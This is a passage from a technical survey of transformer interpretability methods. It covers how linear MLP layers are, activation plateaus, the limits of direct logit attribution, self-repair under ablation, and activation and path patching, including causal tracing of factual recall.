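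| Pythia-2.8B | 32 of 32 | 1.9% (layer 10) | 513% (layer 0) |

In GPT-2 Medium, linearizing any one layer from 2 to 15 worsens performance by between 1.6% and 2.5%. The figures for the few layers tested in Pythia-160M and Pythia-1B don't support Balogh's claim that all six models have middle layers where the effect is under 4%.

When replacing an MLP layer with a linear map barely hurts performance, the layer may be nearly linear, or the rest of the model may hardly depend on it. Balogh did not compare linearising a layer with pruning it, and lists this as a limitation. The distinction matters for the Mary and John task, where Wang and colleagues could ablate any one of the last eleven MLP layers with little effect. Replacing one of those layers with a linear map would probably also have had little effect, whatever the layer computes.

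### Perplexity and fit come apart

Whipp (2026), in *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, measured $R^2$, the share of the variance in a layer's output on held-out text that the best linear map explains. In GPT-2 small, it was 0.79, 0.95 and 0.996 in the first three layers, fell to 0.22 in layer 8, and rose to 0.71 in the last. Whipp found these maps by exact least squares. A linear map trained by gradient descent for 3,000 steps reached only about 0.25 on a layer where the exact solution reached 0.95.

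A high overall $R^2$ can also be misleading. In layer 2 of GPT-2 small, almost all the variance lies along a single direction, and the output along that direction is linear in the input, but the linear map explains only 16% of the variance in the median output dimension. Although layer 0 of Pythia-160M has a slightly lower overall $R^2$ of 0.92, its median dimension reaches 0.89, so that layer is much closer to linear across its output dimensions.

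Whipp then put the linear maps into the models. In a 160-million-parameter Llama-style model, the map for layer 0 explained 96% of the variance but still raised perplexity by 76 points. In the two layers tested in TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters, a linear map explained only 4% to 7% of the variance, yet replacing either layer with one of Whipp's simple fits raised perplexity by just 2.9 to 5.1 points from a base of 19.8. The change in perplexity is therefore not a reliable measure of how linear a layer is. Balogh's figures are useful, but they measure how much the model loses when a layer is made linear rather than how linear the layer already is.

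GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M have the same width, depth and activation function, but $R^2$ in layer 1 is 0.95 for one and 0.45 for the other. Whipp concludes that training, not architecture, determines how linear a layer is. The comparison rules out the GeLU as the explanation, but not other architectural differences. Pythia's attention and MLP layers work in parallel on the same input, while GPT-2's work in sequence. Balogh suspects that this is why GPT-2 is easier to linearise, but neither author tested the effect of this difference alone.

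### Would a polynomial do better?

If most of the non-linearity came from pairs of inputs, a quadratic function would capture it, and an analyst could read the interactions from its coefficients. Belrose and Rigg (2025), in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, derive the best polynomial approximations directly from a layer's weights, on the assumption that its inputs follow a normal distribution or a mixture of them. In the linear case with a single normal distribution, their formulas reduce to

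$$A = W_{\mathrm{out}}\, D\, W_{\mathrm{in}}$$

where $D$ is a diagonal matrix with entries $\mathbb{E}[g'(z_k)]$, the average slope of the activation function at neuron $k$. The best linear map thus replaces each neuron's curve with a straight line of the same average slope. A neuron that is always on gets a slope near one, and a neuron that is on half the time gets a slope near one half, which is wrong on almost every individual input.

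Belrose and Rigg's quadratic approximations explained over 95% of the variance in the output of a small classifier of handwritten digits. They left transformers to future work, and later results on transformers are less encouraging. A full quadratic in GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions has 295,296 second-order coefficients for each output dimension, so Whipp added a much smaller quadratic term, of rank 16, to the best linear map. Across 36 layers in three models, the median gain in $R^2$ was below 0.01 and the largest was 0.13, though a richer quadratic might do better.

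In *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (2026), Balogh fitted polynomials of degree 2 to 7 to the highly non-linear layers of GPT-2 small, and none exceeded an $R^2$ of 0.06. Balogh attributes this to neurons acting largely as switches, which smooth polynomials approximate badly. But Whipp's linear maps alone explain at least 22% of the variance in every layer of the same model, so the two fits are probably not comparable.

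### Where the non-linearity matters

Balogh's perplexity figures average over positions where replacing an MLP layer with a linear map has very different effects. For each position, *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* records $\delta$, the loss with the linear map minus the loss with the original MLP layer. In layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium, the median $\delta$ was only 0.003, but the 95th percentile was 0.45. So at one position in twenty, linearising this single layer cuts the probability of the true next token by more than a third.

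Balogh trained a gate to choose between the linear map and the MLP layer at each position. The gate is a logistic regression on the layer's input, with one weight per dimension and a constant. In GPT-2 models, these gates sent 25% to 56% of positions through the linear map while raising perplexity by less than 1%. However, the gates predicted $\delta$ poorly. Given one position that needs the MLP layer and one that doesn't, a gate ranked them correctly only 54% to 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The choice makes little difference at most positions, so even a poor gate adds little perplexity.

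The need for non-linearity does not seem to be a property of particular words. Balogh listed 221 tokens whose average loss rose sharply in one set of Wikipedia articles when a linear map replaced the MLP layer. Of the 149 that also appeared in other Wikipedia articles, only 47 still showed a sharp rise, and 40 of the 149 had a lower loss with the linear map than with the MLP layer. The correlation between a token's average $\delta$ in the two sets was 0.04, and in fiction it was −0.06.

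Balogh also trained gates on separate parts of the stream. In the last layer, a gate that received only what earlier layers had added did almost as well as the full gate (0.605 against 0.609), and a gate that received only the token's embedding did worse (0.567). This is weaker evidence than the word lists, because all the scores are close to chance and what earlier layers add can itself carry information about the token. Still, given the curvature of the GeLU, one would expect dependence on context.

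### Interactions between pairs

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, measured interactions across the GeLU directly. They approximated the first MLP weight matrix in layer 8 of GPT-2 small by a sum of 1,536 units, each of which reads one direction of the layer's input and adds one vector to the neurons' inputs. For pairs among the 128 units with the strongest downstream effect, they removed each unit separately and both together, and computed the interaction in the layer's output over 8,192 tokens. They divided the size of this interaction by the geometric mean of the two units' separate effects.

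Over all 8,128 pairs, this ratio averaged 0.093, with a 95th percentile of 0.132 and a maximum of 0.221. In the most strongly interacting pair, the separate effects had sizes of 11.1 and 8.1, and the interaction had a size of 2.1. Yan and colleagues call the interactions "widespread but typically moderate".

Layer 8 is also where Whipp's linear map did worst. The two findings are compatible, partly because removing one unit out of 1,536 is a small change, and the GeLU is nearly linear over small changes. There are also so many pairs that an additive account could be nearly right for any two units but badly wrong for all of them together. Suppose 128 units each have an effect of size 1, in unrelated directions. Their sum then has a size of about $\sqrt{128}$, or 11. If all 8,128 pairwise interactions had a size of 0.093 and also pointed in unrelated directions, their sum would have a size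 of about $0.093\sqrt{8128}$, or 8.

### Activation plateaus

Larger changes to the residual stream show that the model as a whole is non-linear. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) took two prompts that differ in their last token and recorded the stream at that token after the first layer, giving vectors $A$ and $B$. They replaced $A$ with $A + \alpha(B - A)$, raised $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 in small steps, and measured how far the final stream moved from its original value. If the later layers were linear, this distance would grow in proportion to $\alpha$.

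Between two similar prompts, ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed almost linearly. But between "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same sentence ending in "was in", the output barely moved at first, changed abruptly partway, and then barely moved again. The flat stretches are called activation plateaus. Models with random weights gave nearly straight lines, and the jumps became sharper during training. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma.

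Attention and normalisation could also produce such curves. To find the source, Shinkle (2025), in *Activation Plateaus: Where and How They Emerge*, repeated the experiment in GPT-2 Large while fixing the outputs of one type of layer at their average over all the steps. The plateaus disappeared when the MLP outputs were fixed, but remained when the attention outputs were fixed. They also remained in a version of the model without layer normalisation. The plateaus grew flatter with each additional layer between the intervention and the measurement, so no single MLP layer creates them.

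A plateau can make the same two components look like an AND or an OR. Suppose the jump lies at $\alpha = 0.5$ and each component supplies 40% of the difference between $A$ and $B$. Starting from $A$, adding either component barely changes the output, but adding both raises $\alpha$ to 0.8, past the jump, so they look like an AND. Starting from $B$, removing either one also barely changes the output, but removing both lowers $\alpha$ to 0.2, back past the jump, so they look like an OR. An experimenter who tested the components one at a time would conclude that neither matters.

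Real activations may be unusual in having such pronounced plateaus around them. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) built artificial activations by adding up directions that a separate network had learned from real ones, and found less pronounced plateaus around the artificial activations.

### From one layer to many

Linearising several layers together also raises perplexity by more than the single-layer results would predict. If linearising each of twelve layers separately raises perplexity by at most 2.5%, the compounded increase is at most 34%. When Balogh linearised layers 4 to 15 of GPT-2 Medium together, perplexity rose by 246%. Linearising only layers 10 to 13 raised it by 17.9%, against a compounded maximum of about 10%. The comparison is rough because the single-layer tests used a different stretch of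 text, but that is unlikely to explain the sevenfold gap between 34% and 246%.

*Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* also reports that five layers can become linear "at zero cost". This holds only after fine-tuning the remaining layers, and fine-tuning on Wikipedia text lowers perplexity on Wikipedia text by itself. Whipp checked this by fine-tuning an intact MLP layer of GPT-2 small for as long as its replacements. Perplexity fell by 20.7 points with the intact layer and by 17.3 with the best replacement.

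Balogh's control supports the same conclusion. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered perplexity by 14.8%, more than the 10.2% that Balogh obtained with four frozen linear layers. The only version that did better than ordinary fine-tuning, at 17.3%, kept the MLP layers and used learned gates to mix their outputs with those of the linear maps. Fine-tuning also changes the model, so its success doesn't show that contributions were additive in the original.

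A small average increase in loss also does not show that a particular behaviour is additive. The choice between "Mary" and "John" could occur at one of the roughly one in twenty positions where a linear map makes the prediction much worse. To find out, a researcher would have to linearise the layer, measure the logit difference on prompts that involve this choice, and check that the linear version also responds correctly when earlier components are ablated.

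Extrapolating to larger models is even riskier. Within the Pythia family, the median penalty for linearising a layer falls with model size, but the penalty for layer 0 rises from 27% at one billion parameters to 513% at 2.8 billion, the largest model Balogh tested. Janiak and colleagues tested models with up to seven billion parameters, and the jumps between plateaus became steeper with size in both model families they compared.

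## When does reading a component's output straight into the prediction mislead?

Direct logit attribution turns each term of the residual sum into a contribution to the prediction. It needs only one run of the model, and the contributions add up exactly. It misleads when later components respond to a term, because they may cancel a term that seemed important or produce a large effect from one that seemed irrelevant.

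### The calculation

For the prompt about Mary and John, a researcher runs the model once and records every component's output at the last token, along with the final normalisation's divisor $\sigma$. If $\tilde{u}$ stands for an unembedding vector that includes the linear parts of the normalisation, a component with output $c$ has the attribution

$$\mathrm{DLA}(c) = \frac{(\tilde{u}_{\text{Mary}} - \tilde{u}_{\text{John}}) \cdot c}{\sigma}$$

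If the dot product is 30 and $\sigma$ is 10, the component adds 3 to the logit difference.

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) shows that this attribution is the component's direct effect as long as $\sigma$ keeps its original value. Setting the component's output to zero, with everything else unchanged, lowers the logit difference by exactly the attribution. Letting $\sigma$ change introduces the error that Baroni and colleagues measured.

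Direct logit attribution leaves out any effect a component has through later components. A component's output at an earlier token can reach the last token only through a later attention head, so it has no direct effect on the prediction there. For example, the duplicate-token heads write their output at the second "John", so direct logit attribution gives that output a score of zero.

### The logit lens

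A researcher can also apply the unembedding to the whole stream partway through the model. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced this technique, the logit lens, in 2020. *What do your logits know?* (2026) describes the result as what the model would predict if no later layer added anything.

In early and middle layers, reading a component's output directly through the unembedding often gives a result close to noise. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) reports that decoding what individual units write in the middle layers has an accuracy of about 0.05 to 0.08 with the raw unembedding and 0.30 to 0.36 with a learned linear map in front of it. The usual explanation is that middle layers store information along different directions from the ones the unembedding uses. The arithmetic of the direct effect is still correct in these layers, but it reveals little about what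 a unit is for.

The tuned lens trains one such map per layer to reproduce the model's final prediction. As Barez and colleagues note, this can hide intermediate steps, because the map may skip ahead to the answer. The Jacobian lens instead uses the derivative of the final stream with respect to the stream at a given layer, averaged over a thousand prompts. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out that the logit lens is the special case in which this derivative is the identity matrix, meaning that later layers would pass on every change unaltered. A newer version of the Jacobian lens sorts activations into eight clusters and averages within each, which makes sense if the later layers respond differently to different inputs.

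### Three small networks

Suppose a head writes an amount $h$ to the residual stream, a single MLP neuron comes after it, and all other components together add 2 to the logit difference. We hold $\sigma$ fixed at 1.

- **Erasure.** The head writes 3 units in favour of "Mary", and the neuron adds $-\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ in the same direction.
- **Backup.** The head writes the same 3 units, but the neuron adds $\mathrm{ReLU}(3-h)$.
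- **Relay.** The head writes 1 unit in a direction that affects neither name's logit, and the neuron adds $4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ in favour of "Mary".

| Network | Head's direct effect | Logit difference, intact | Logit difference, head ablated | Head's total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | 3 | 2 + 3 − 3 = 2 | 2 + 0 + 0 = 2 | 0 |
| Backup | 3 | 2 + 3 + 0 = 5 | 2 + 0 + 3 = 5 | 0 |
| Relay | 0 | 2 + 0 + 4 = 6 | 2 + 0 + 0 = 2 | 4 |

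The first two networks follow toy models by McGrath and colleagues. In the erasure network, direct logit attribution gives two large contributions that cancel, and removing the head would not change the prediction. In the backup network, the head supplies the 3 units in the intact run, and the ablation is what misleads. In the relay network, direct logit attribution assigns all 4 units to the neuron and none to the head that activated it.

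A gap between direct and total effects can arise even when the later layers are linear. As $h$ goes from 0 to 3, the erasure and backup neurons both respond along a straight line with a slope of −1, and a linear layer could do the same. If all later layers were linear, a researcher could work out the slope once and use it to correct every attribution, but with non-linear layers the slope can change from prompt to prompt.

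### Erasure in a trained model

Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, followed the output of one first-layer head through a four-layer model. It stayed nearly intact until the third attention layer, where six of the eight heads wrote in the opposite direction and together removed about 91% of it. When the researchers subtracted the first head's output from what those six heads carry over, 91% of it survived the layer, compared with 12% in a normal run, so the six heads were responding to the first one.

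This makes it easy to find prompts where the attribution is misleading about the head's role. After "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model predicts "bottom", and direct logit attribution shows the first-layer head favouring "bottom" over "top". But the attribution stayed about the same when Janiak and colleagues fed the head unrelated text, so the head cannot have been using the cupboard sentence. For the heads with the highest attributions on the same prompt, the attributions changed sharply under this test. Janiak and colleagues recommend comparing prompts with different correct answers and checking the results with activation patching, which replaces a component's output with its output on another prompt.

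### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues compared direct and total effects in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 prompts that require recalling a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. For every attention and MLP layer, they computed the direct effect on the logit of the model's top token, relative to the average logit. They then ablated the layer by replacing its output with outputs from other prompts, using 15 of these prompts for each test.

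For most prompts and layers, ablation did less damage than expected from the direct effect, even though it also deprives later layers of their usual input. The two measures were only weakly related, except in the late layers.

To find out why, McGrath and colleagues recomputed the direct effect of every later layer after each ablation. In one example, they ablated attention layer 18, and attention layer 20 then contributed much more than before, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this compensation the Hydra effect. Several late MLP layers, which lowered the top token's logit in the intact model, lowered it less once the attention layer that had promoted the token was ablated. The model therefore showed both the backup and erasure patterns.

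Across all prompts, compensation correlated most strongly with an attention layer's direct effect at layer 23 of 32, where a linear fit explained 92% of the variance. Almost all of the compensation there came from MLP layers erasing less. After ablations earlier in the network, other attention layers contributed more of the compensation. At the middle layers where these effects were strongest, the MLP and attention layers together restored about 70% of the lost logit, so an attention layer with a direct effect of 1 would have a total effect of only about 0.3. The first layers instead had large total effects and almost no direct effect.

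Wang and colleagues suggested that GPT-2 small developed its backup heads because of dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network. DeepMind trained Chinchilla without dropout, and it also compensated when an attention layer was ablated, so dropout can't be the only cause. But ablating a whole layer is a drastic change, and the experiment covered only one kind of prompt.

### Splitting self-repair into parts

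Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads on ordinary training text. They define self-repair as the actual change in the right token's logit minus the change in the head's own direct effect:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

If ablating a head with a direct effect of 0.5 lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Across a million tokens, many heads in Pythia-1B showed this pattern, with ablation lowering the logit by less than the head's direct effect. The same happened for heads in later layers of GPT-2 and Llama models.

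Rushing and Nanda split this quantity into the changes in later heads' direct effects, the changes in later MLP layers' direct effects, and a remainder, which they attribute to the final normalisation.

The normalisation part needs no later component at all. A head's output often points partly in the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing it shortens the stream. The normalisation then divides everything else by a smaller number. If the divisor goes from $S$ to $S'$ and no other component responds,

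$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

If the correct token's logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02, then the logit changes by 0.20 − 0.51 = −0.31 instead of −0.5. Normalisation offsets 38% of the loss.

Rushing and Nanda found that in many layers of the models they tested, normalisation offset an average of around 30% of a head's direct effect. They present this figure as a rough indication. It covers only the 2% of tokens on which each head had its largest direct effect, and they clipped each percentage to between 0 and 100 because the raw ratios were often extreme. They add in an appendix that the figure could also mean that normalisation outweighed the whole direct effect in 30% of cases.

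When a head is ablated, the MLP layers' share of the compensation comes largely from neurons that stop erasing the head's output. If a head adds $x$ to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting $0.7x$, ablating the head removes both, and the logit falls by only $0.3x$. A few neurons can account for much of this compensation. In Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most restored at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But different neurons compensate on different prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no single neuron was among the ten strongest compensators on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

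This turnover is probably one reason self-repair varies so much between prompts. Normalisation may be another, since the first term in its formula depends on the token's whole logit, most of which may have nothing to do with the ablated head. The ablation also adds noise, because the replacement output comes from a random piece of text. For some heads, Rushing and Nanda found no clear relation between the direct effect and the change in the logit. Sometimes the correct token's logit even rose after they ablated a head that had been promoting it. A fixed correction, such as assuming that self-repair always restores 70% of the lost effect, would therefore fail on individual prompts.

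Rushing and Nanda argue that researchers can still use ablation to identify the components involved in a task. A few components matter far more than the rest, so even a large proportional error in their measured effects usually leaves them ranked at the top. An error is more likely to change whether a component near the cut-off is selected.

### Models without layer normalisation

One of these three sources disappears if the model has no normalisation. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, removed normalisation from GPT-2 small, and Baroni and colleagues extended this to all four sizes of GPT-2. They replaced $\sigma$ with a constant in one normalisation step at a time and fine-tuned the model before moving on to the next.

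Removing normalisation raised the loss only slightly on most text. On a filtered dataset, the loss was 0.03 to 0.10 higher than that of the best comparison model. On the unfiltered version, a few sequences raised the largest model's average loss to 130. Fine-tuning alone does not explain why direct logit attribution became exact in GPT-2 small, because the error was 58% after fine-tuning with normalisation left in.

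The new models were also overconfident, which points to an effect that a fixed $\sigma$ leaves out. GPT-2's last MLP layer contains "confidence neurons", which write large vectors that affect all tokens' logits about equally. These neurons work mainly through the normalisation. They lengthen the stream vector, which increases $\sigma$ and so shrinks the differences between logits. Ablating three of them in GPT-2 Medium increased the loss, but had no effect in the version without normalisation. Direct logit attribution on the original model would attribute almost no effect on the prediction to these neurons, even though no component comes after them.

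The gap between direct and total effects remains, because later heads and MLP layers still respond to what earlier ones write. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the results of activation patching, and Baroni and colleagues also found that removing normalisation did not make it more accurate. They suspect that the other non-linearities are the reason.

### Newer models

In several newer model families, layers partly cancel each other's output even without ablation. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared the vectors that successive layers add to the residual stream. In Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, the cosine similarity between neighbouring layers averaged about −0.2 and went as low as −0.4. If two layers write vectors of equal length, a cosine of −0.2 means the second cancels a fifth of the first. MLP layers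 did most of the cancelling, mainly in the first two-thirds of the network.

When Patrawala and colleagues doubled a layer's output, the next layer opposed it more strongly, so the opposition is a response to that output. The next layer tended to reverse some directions in the output completely and reinforce others by about half. The pattern was absent in GPT-2 and Phi, so experiments on GPT-2 may understate how much of a layer's output the next layer cancels in newer models.

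Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, tested whether later components compensate only after a failure. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to judge statements true or false. In each model they found one or two neurons that accounted for more than half of the verdict, and gradually changed their values from those on a true statement to those on its false counterpart, or the reverse. They then measured the total effect of 81 later neurons and other directions.

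Of the 81 components, 68 responded roughly in a straight line, and 52 of those opposed the original signal. A component that switches on only after a loss would instead stay flat and then rise. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the opposition already exists in the intact model and that ablation only releases it. This fits the erasure and backup networks above, whose neurons have the same slope and differ only in their starting point. Seven of the ten heads they could test in GPT-2 small's circuit for the Mary and John task behaved the same way.

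Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation that Ahmad and colleagues checked, far less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate. Both could be right, because removing a head often shortens the stream, while swapping a neuron's value for its value on a matched statement may not. The straight lines held only between the two natural values, on a single task, and for directions chosen because they promote or suppress words about truth. In models with two main neurons, a small change to both moved the later components by more than the sum of the effects of changing each alone.

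### The case for reading directly

Direct logit attribution needs only one run of GPT-2 small to give all 157 contributions, while measuring the total effects by ablation takes another run for each component. Direct logit attribution is therefore a good source of hypotheses. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) used it on a model trained to place digits in a grid, and found a head that lowers a digit's logit throughout columns that already contain it. The attention pattern supported this reading, since the head attends to earlier placements in those columns.

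The method is also most accurate near the output. No component comes after the last MLP layer, so its direct and total effects differ only through $\sigma$. The same is true of the last attention heads in models such as Pythia, which run attention and MLP layers in parallel. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) found that skipping a layer in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B changed later layers' outputs less than skipping one in the first half. Direct readings should therefore miss less in the second half.

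*Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) is the strongest recent defence of reading outputs this way, and it accepts that most contributions cancel. Across 18 models, the contributions against the predicted token were typically seven times as large as the net contribution. If the components raise a token's logit by 10 overall, that would mean about 80 in favour and 70 against. A prediction seems to depend on thousands of components when contributions are measured against their combined size, but it depends on dozens when they are measured against the net.

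Oskin then tested the short list by deletion. In a model with GPT-2 small's architecture, keeping eight well-chosen neurons and attention channels at the last position and setting all the others there to zero was enough to produce the same token. Keeping eight random ones never produced it in 115 predictions. The test left the components at earlier positions running, so it shows which components are enough to finish the prediction at the last position, given what the model has computed at earlier ones.

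## What does activation patching fix, and what does it leave open?

Activation patching includes a component's effects through later components, which direct logit attribution leaves out. A researcher replaces the component's output with the one it produced on another prompt, runs the rest of the model, and measures how the prediction changes. The method assumes nothing about how later layers respond, so it correctly measures the total effect of that replacement even when those layers are highly non-linear. But the effects of separate replacements need not sum to the effect of making them together, and each effect depends on which replacement output the researcher chose.

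### The procedure

The method needs a clean prompt, on which the model shows the behaviour, and a corrupted prompt, which closely matches it but has a different answer. For "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the corrupted prompt could make Mary the giver, so that the right answer becomes "John". The researcher then takes three steps:

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and save the chosen component's output, $c'$.
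2. Run the model on the clean prompt, but replace the component's output $c$ with $c'$.
3. Let all later components recompute, and compare the logit difference with that of the ordinary clean run.

If $Y(x)$ is the logit difference on the clean prompt, the effect is

$$Y(x) - Y(x \mid c \leftarrow c')$$

The third step recomputes every later attention weight, neuron activation and normalisation factor. Patching therefore assigns the relay network's head its total effect of 4 instead of 0, even though that head works only through a later neuron. But patching does not undo compensation, so the backup network's head still gets 0.

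Ablation works like patching but inserts an uninformative value. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) recommends patching in most situations because a matched prompt isolates one property. To complete "The Colosseum is in", a model must identify the language, the landmark and the kind of fact required, and ablation may disrupt any of these. Patching from "The Louvre is in" picks out the components that respond to the landmark, while patching from an Italian translation picks out those that respond to the language.

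### Noising and denoising

In noising, the researcher puts corrupted activations into the clean run and measures how much of the behaviour is lost. Denoising is the reverse, where the researcher puts clean activations into the corrupted run and measures how much of the behaviour returns. If the later layers were linear, the two measurements would be equal.

The AND and OR networks show how much the effects of noising and denoising can differ. Suppose both signals are present on the clean prompt ($u = v = 1$) and absent on the corrupted one ($u = v = 0$). In the AND network, noising $u$ changes the output from $f(1,1) = 1$ to $f(0,1) = 0$, an effect of 1. Denoising $u$ has an effect of 0, because $f(0,0)$ and $f(1,0)$ are both 0.

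| Network | Procedure | Effect of $u$ | Effect of $v$ | Sum of effects | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | Noising | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| AND | Denoising | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| OR | Noising | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| OR | Denoising | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Going from the corrupted to the clean prompt changes the output by 1 in both networks, but the separate effects always sum to 0 or 2. So the numbers in the table, though measured correctly, are not shares of the total change.

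The noising effect minus the denoising effect equals the interaction, which is +1 for AND and −1 for OR. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the same relation holds for any single component of a transformer, where the interaction is between the component and everything that bypasses it.

Heimersheim and Nanda explain that noising tests whether an activation is necessary to keep the behaviour, while denoising tests whether it is sufficient to restore it. Noising finds both inputs of an AND and misses both inputs of an OR, and denoising does the reverse, so a researcher who uses only one will miss one kind of circuit.

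Noising and denoising can also give different results when one component feeds into another. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer fires when it receives both words. Noising the head, the neuron or either word's embedding breaks the completion. Denoising restores it only at the neuron, because the neuron's saved activation already reflects clean versions of everything before it. A component that restores the behaviour by itself may therefore only be passing on what earlier components computed.

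Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, used the disagreement between noising and denoising to sort the connections between components in GPT-2 small. They labelled a connection AND if only noising found it, OR if only denoising found it, and "adder" if both did. On the Mary and John task, the OR gates took their inputs almost entirely from components with the same role, as one would expect of backup heads, while the AND gates combined components with different roles. Removing two connections from an AND gate did about as much damage as removing one, but removing two from an adder did considerably more damage than removing one.

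The labels depend on where each search stops. If noising keeps more connections than denoising, some true adders will look like AND gates. Chen and colleagues deal with this by keeping the same number of connections from each search, which is a reasonable convention but doesn't guarantee that the two cut-offs match. A real connection can also be only partly additive. Even so, the adders contributed far more to the output than the other two types, which gives some support to additive accounts of this task.

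### Patching a single path

Replacing a head's output changes what every later component receives, so its total effect doesn't show which of them passed the change on. Path patching changes what only one chosen component receives. The residual sum makes this easy. If the sender's output is $c$ on the clean prompt and $c'$ on the corrupted one, the researcher gives the receiver

$$x + (c' - c)$$

in place of its usual input $x$, and leaves the other components' inputs alone. The researcher then computes the receiver's new output, patches it into a clean run, and lets everything after the receiver recompute. If the receiver is the unembedding itself, the result is the sender's direct effect.

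Path patching distinguishes cases that look the same under ordinary patching. Heimersheim and Nanda describe one circuit in which component A affects the output only through B, and another in which A affects it directly while B reads A's output and amplifies or cancels it. In the erasure network, ordinary patching shows no effect from the head. With path patching, replacing the head's 3 units with 0 lowers the logit difference by 3 along the direct path and raises it by 3 through the neuron.

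Those two effects add up because the paths meet only at the final sum. When two paths meet inside an MLP layer, the problem in the table recurs. The paths from $u$ and $v$ into the AND neuron each have an effect of 1 under noising and 0 under denoising. There are also many more paths than components. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) count 32,491 direct connections between components in GPT-2 small, not including longer paths.

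### Where does a model recall a fact?

Causal tracing is the best-known use of denoising and a good test of how much denoising can establish. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* to look for where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, recalls facts such as the Space Needle being in Seattle. They made the corrupted run by adding random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens ("The Space Needle"), then restored clean activations one place at a time.

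Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token, after layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs there recovered only 1.6.

Restoring the clean stream at an early layer could recover the answer directly or through the later MLP layers that process it. To distinguish these possibilities, Meng and colleagues repeated the experiment with the MLP outputs at that token frozen at their values from the corrupted run. Early states lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. Freezing the attention outputs instead produced no such pattern. Meng and colleagues concluded that middle MLP layers recall facts about the subject as the model processes its last token,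 and that attention later carries the result to the end of the prompt. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) applied the same method to GPT-J and again found that freezing the MLP layers made a large difference.

The frozen runs are good evidence that early states act through MLP layers, but weaker evidence about any particular layer, because the gap includes the frozen layers' joint effects. Later work has disputed the layer-specific reading in three ways.

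The noise itself may have sharpened the peak around layer 16. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, repeated the tracing on 145 pairs of prompts, replacing the subject with another real one ("The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum") instead of adding noise. That peak mostly disappeared. The peak was two to five times as high with noise as with replacement, depending on how many layers they restored at once. Zhang and Nanda don't conclude that the noise results are illusory, and on some arithmetic tasks replacement gave the sharper peak. The GPT-J result doesn't settle this, since it came from the same tracing method.

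The size of the peak also depends on restoring several layers together. Meng and colleagues restored adjacent MLP layers jointly, and Zhang and Nanda compared this with restoring each layer separately and adding up the effects. With windows of three, five and ten layers, the joint effect at the peak was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum, and restoring single layers produced only a weak peak. If the MLP layers contributed additively, these ratios would all be 1. Zhang and Nanda suggest that the layers may together perform a step that no single layer can, or that restoring a whole window keeps corrupted information from re-entering between its layers.

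The third dispute is about whether a successful edit shows where a fact is stored. Meng and colleagues tested their account by changing the weights of one middle MLP layer so that the model would state a new fact, and 99.8% of the edits succeeded on one standard benchmark. But *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) reports differences between where causal tracing locates a fact and where editing works. These differences can arise because later layers respond to any vector that favours the new answer, whether or not the edited layer supplied the old one. A successful edit therefore shows that a layer can control the answer, but not that the fact was stored there.

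### The gradient shortcut

Patching every component separately is expensive. On a prompt of 1,024 tokens, Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion neuron activations to test, each of which needs its own run. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2022, estimates all the effects at once from two forward runs and one backward pass, the calculation that gives the gradient of the output with respect to every activation. The estimated change in the logit difference is

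$$Y(x \mid c \leftarrow c') - Y(x) \;\approx\; (c' - c)^{\top}\, \frac{\partial Y}{\partial c}$$

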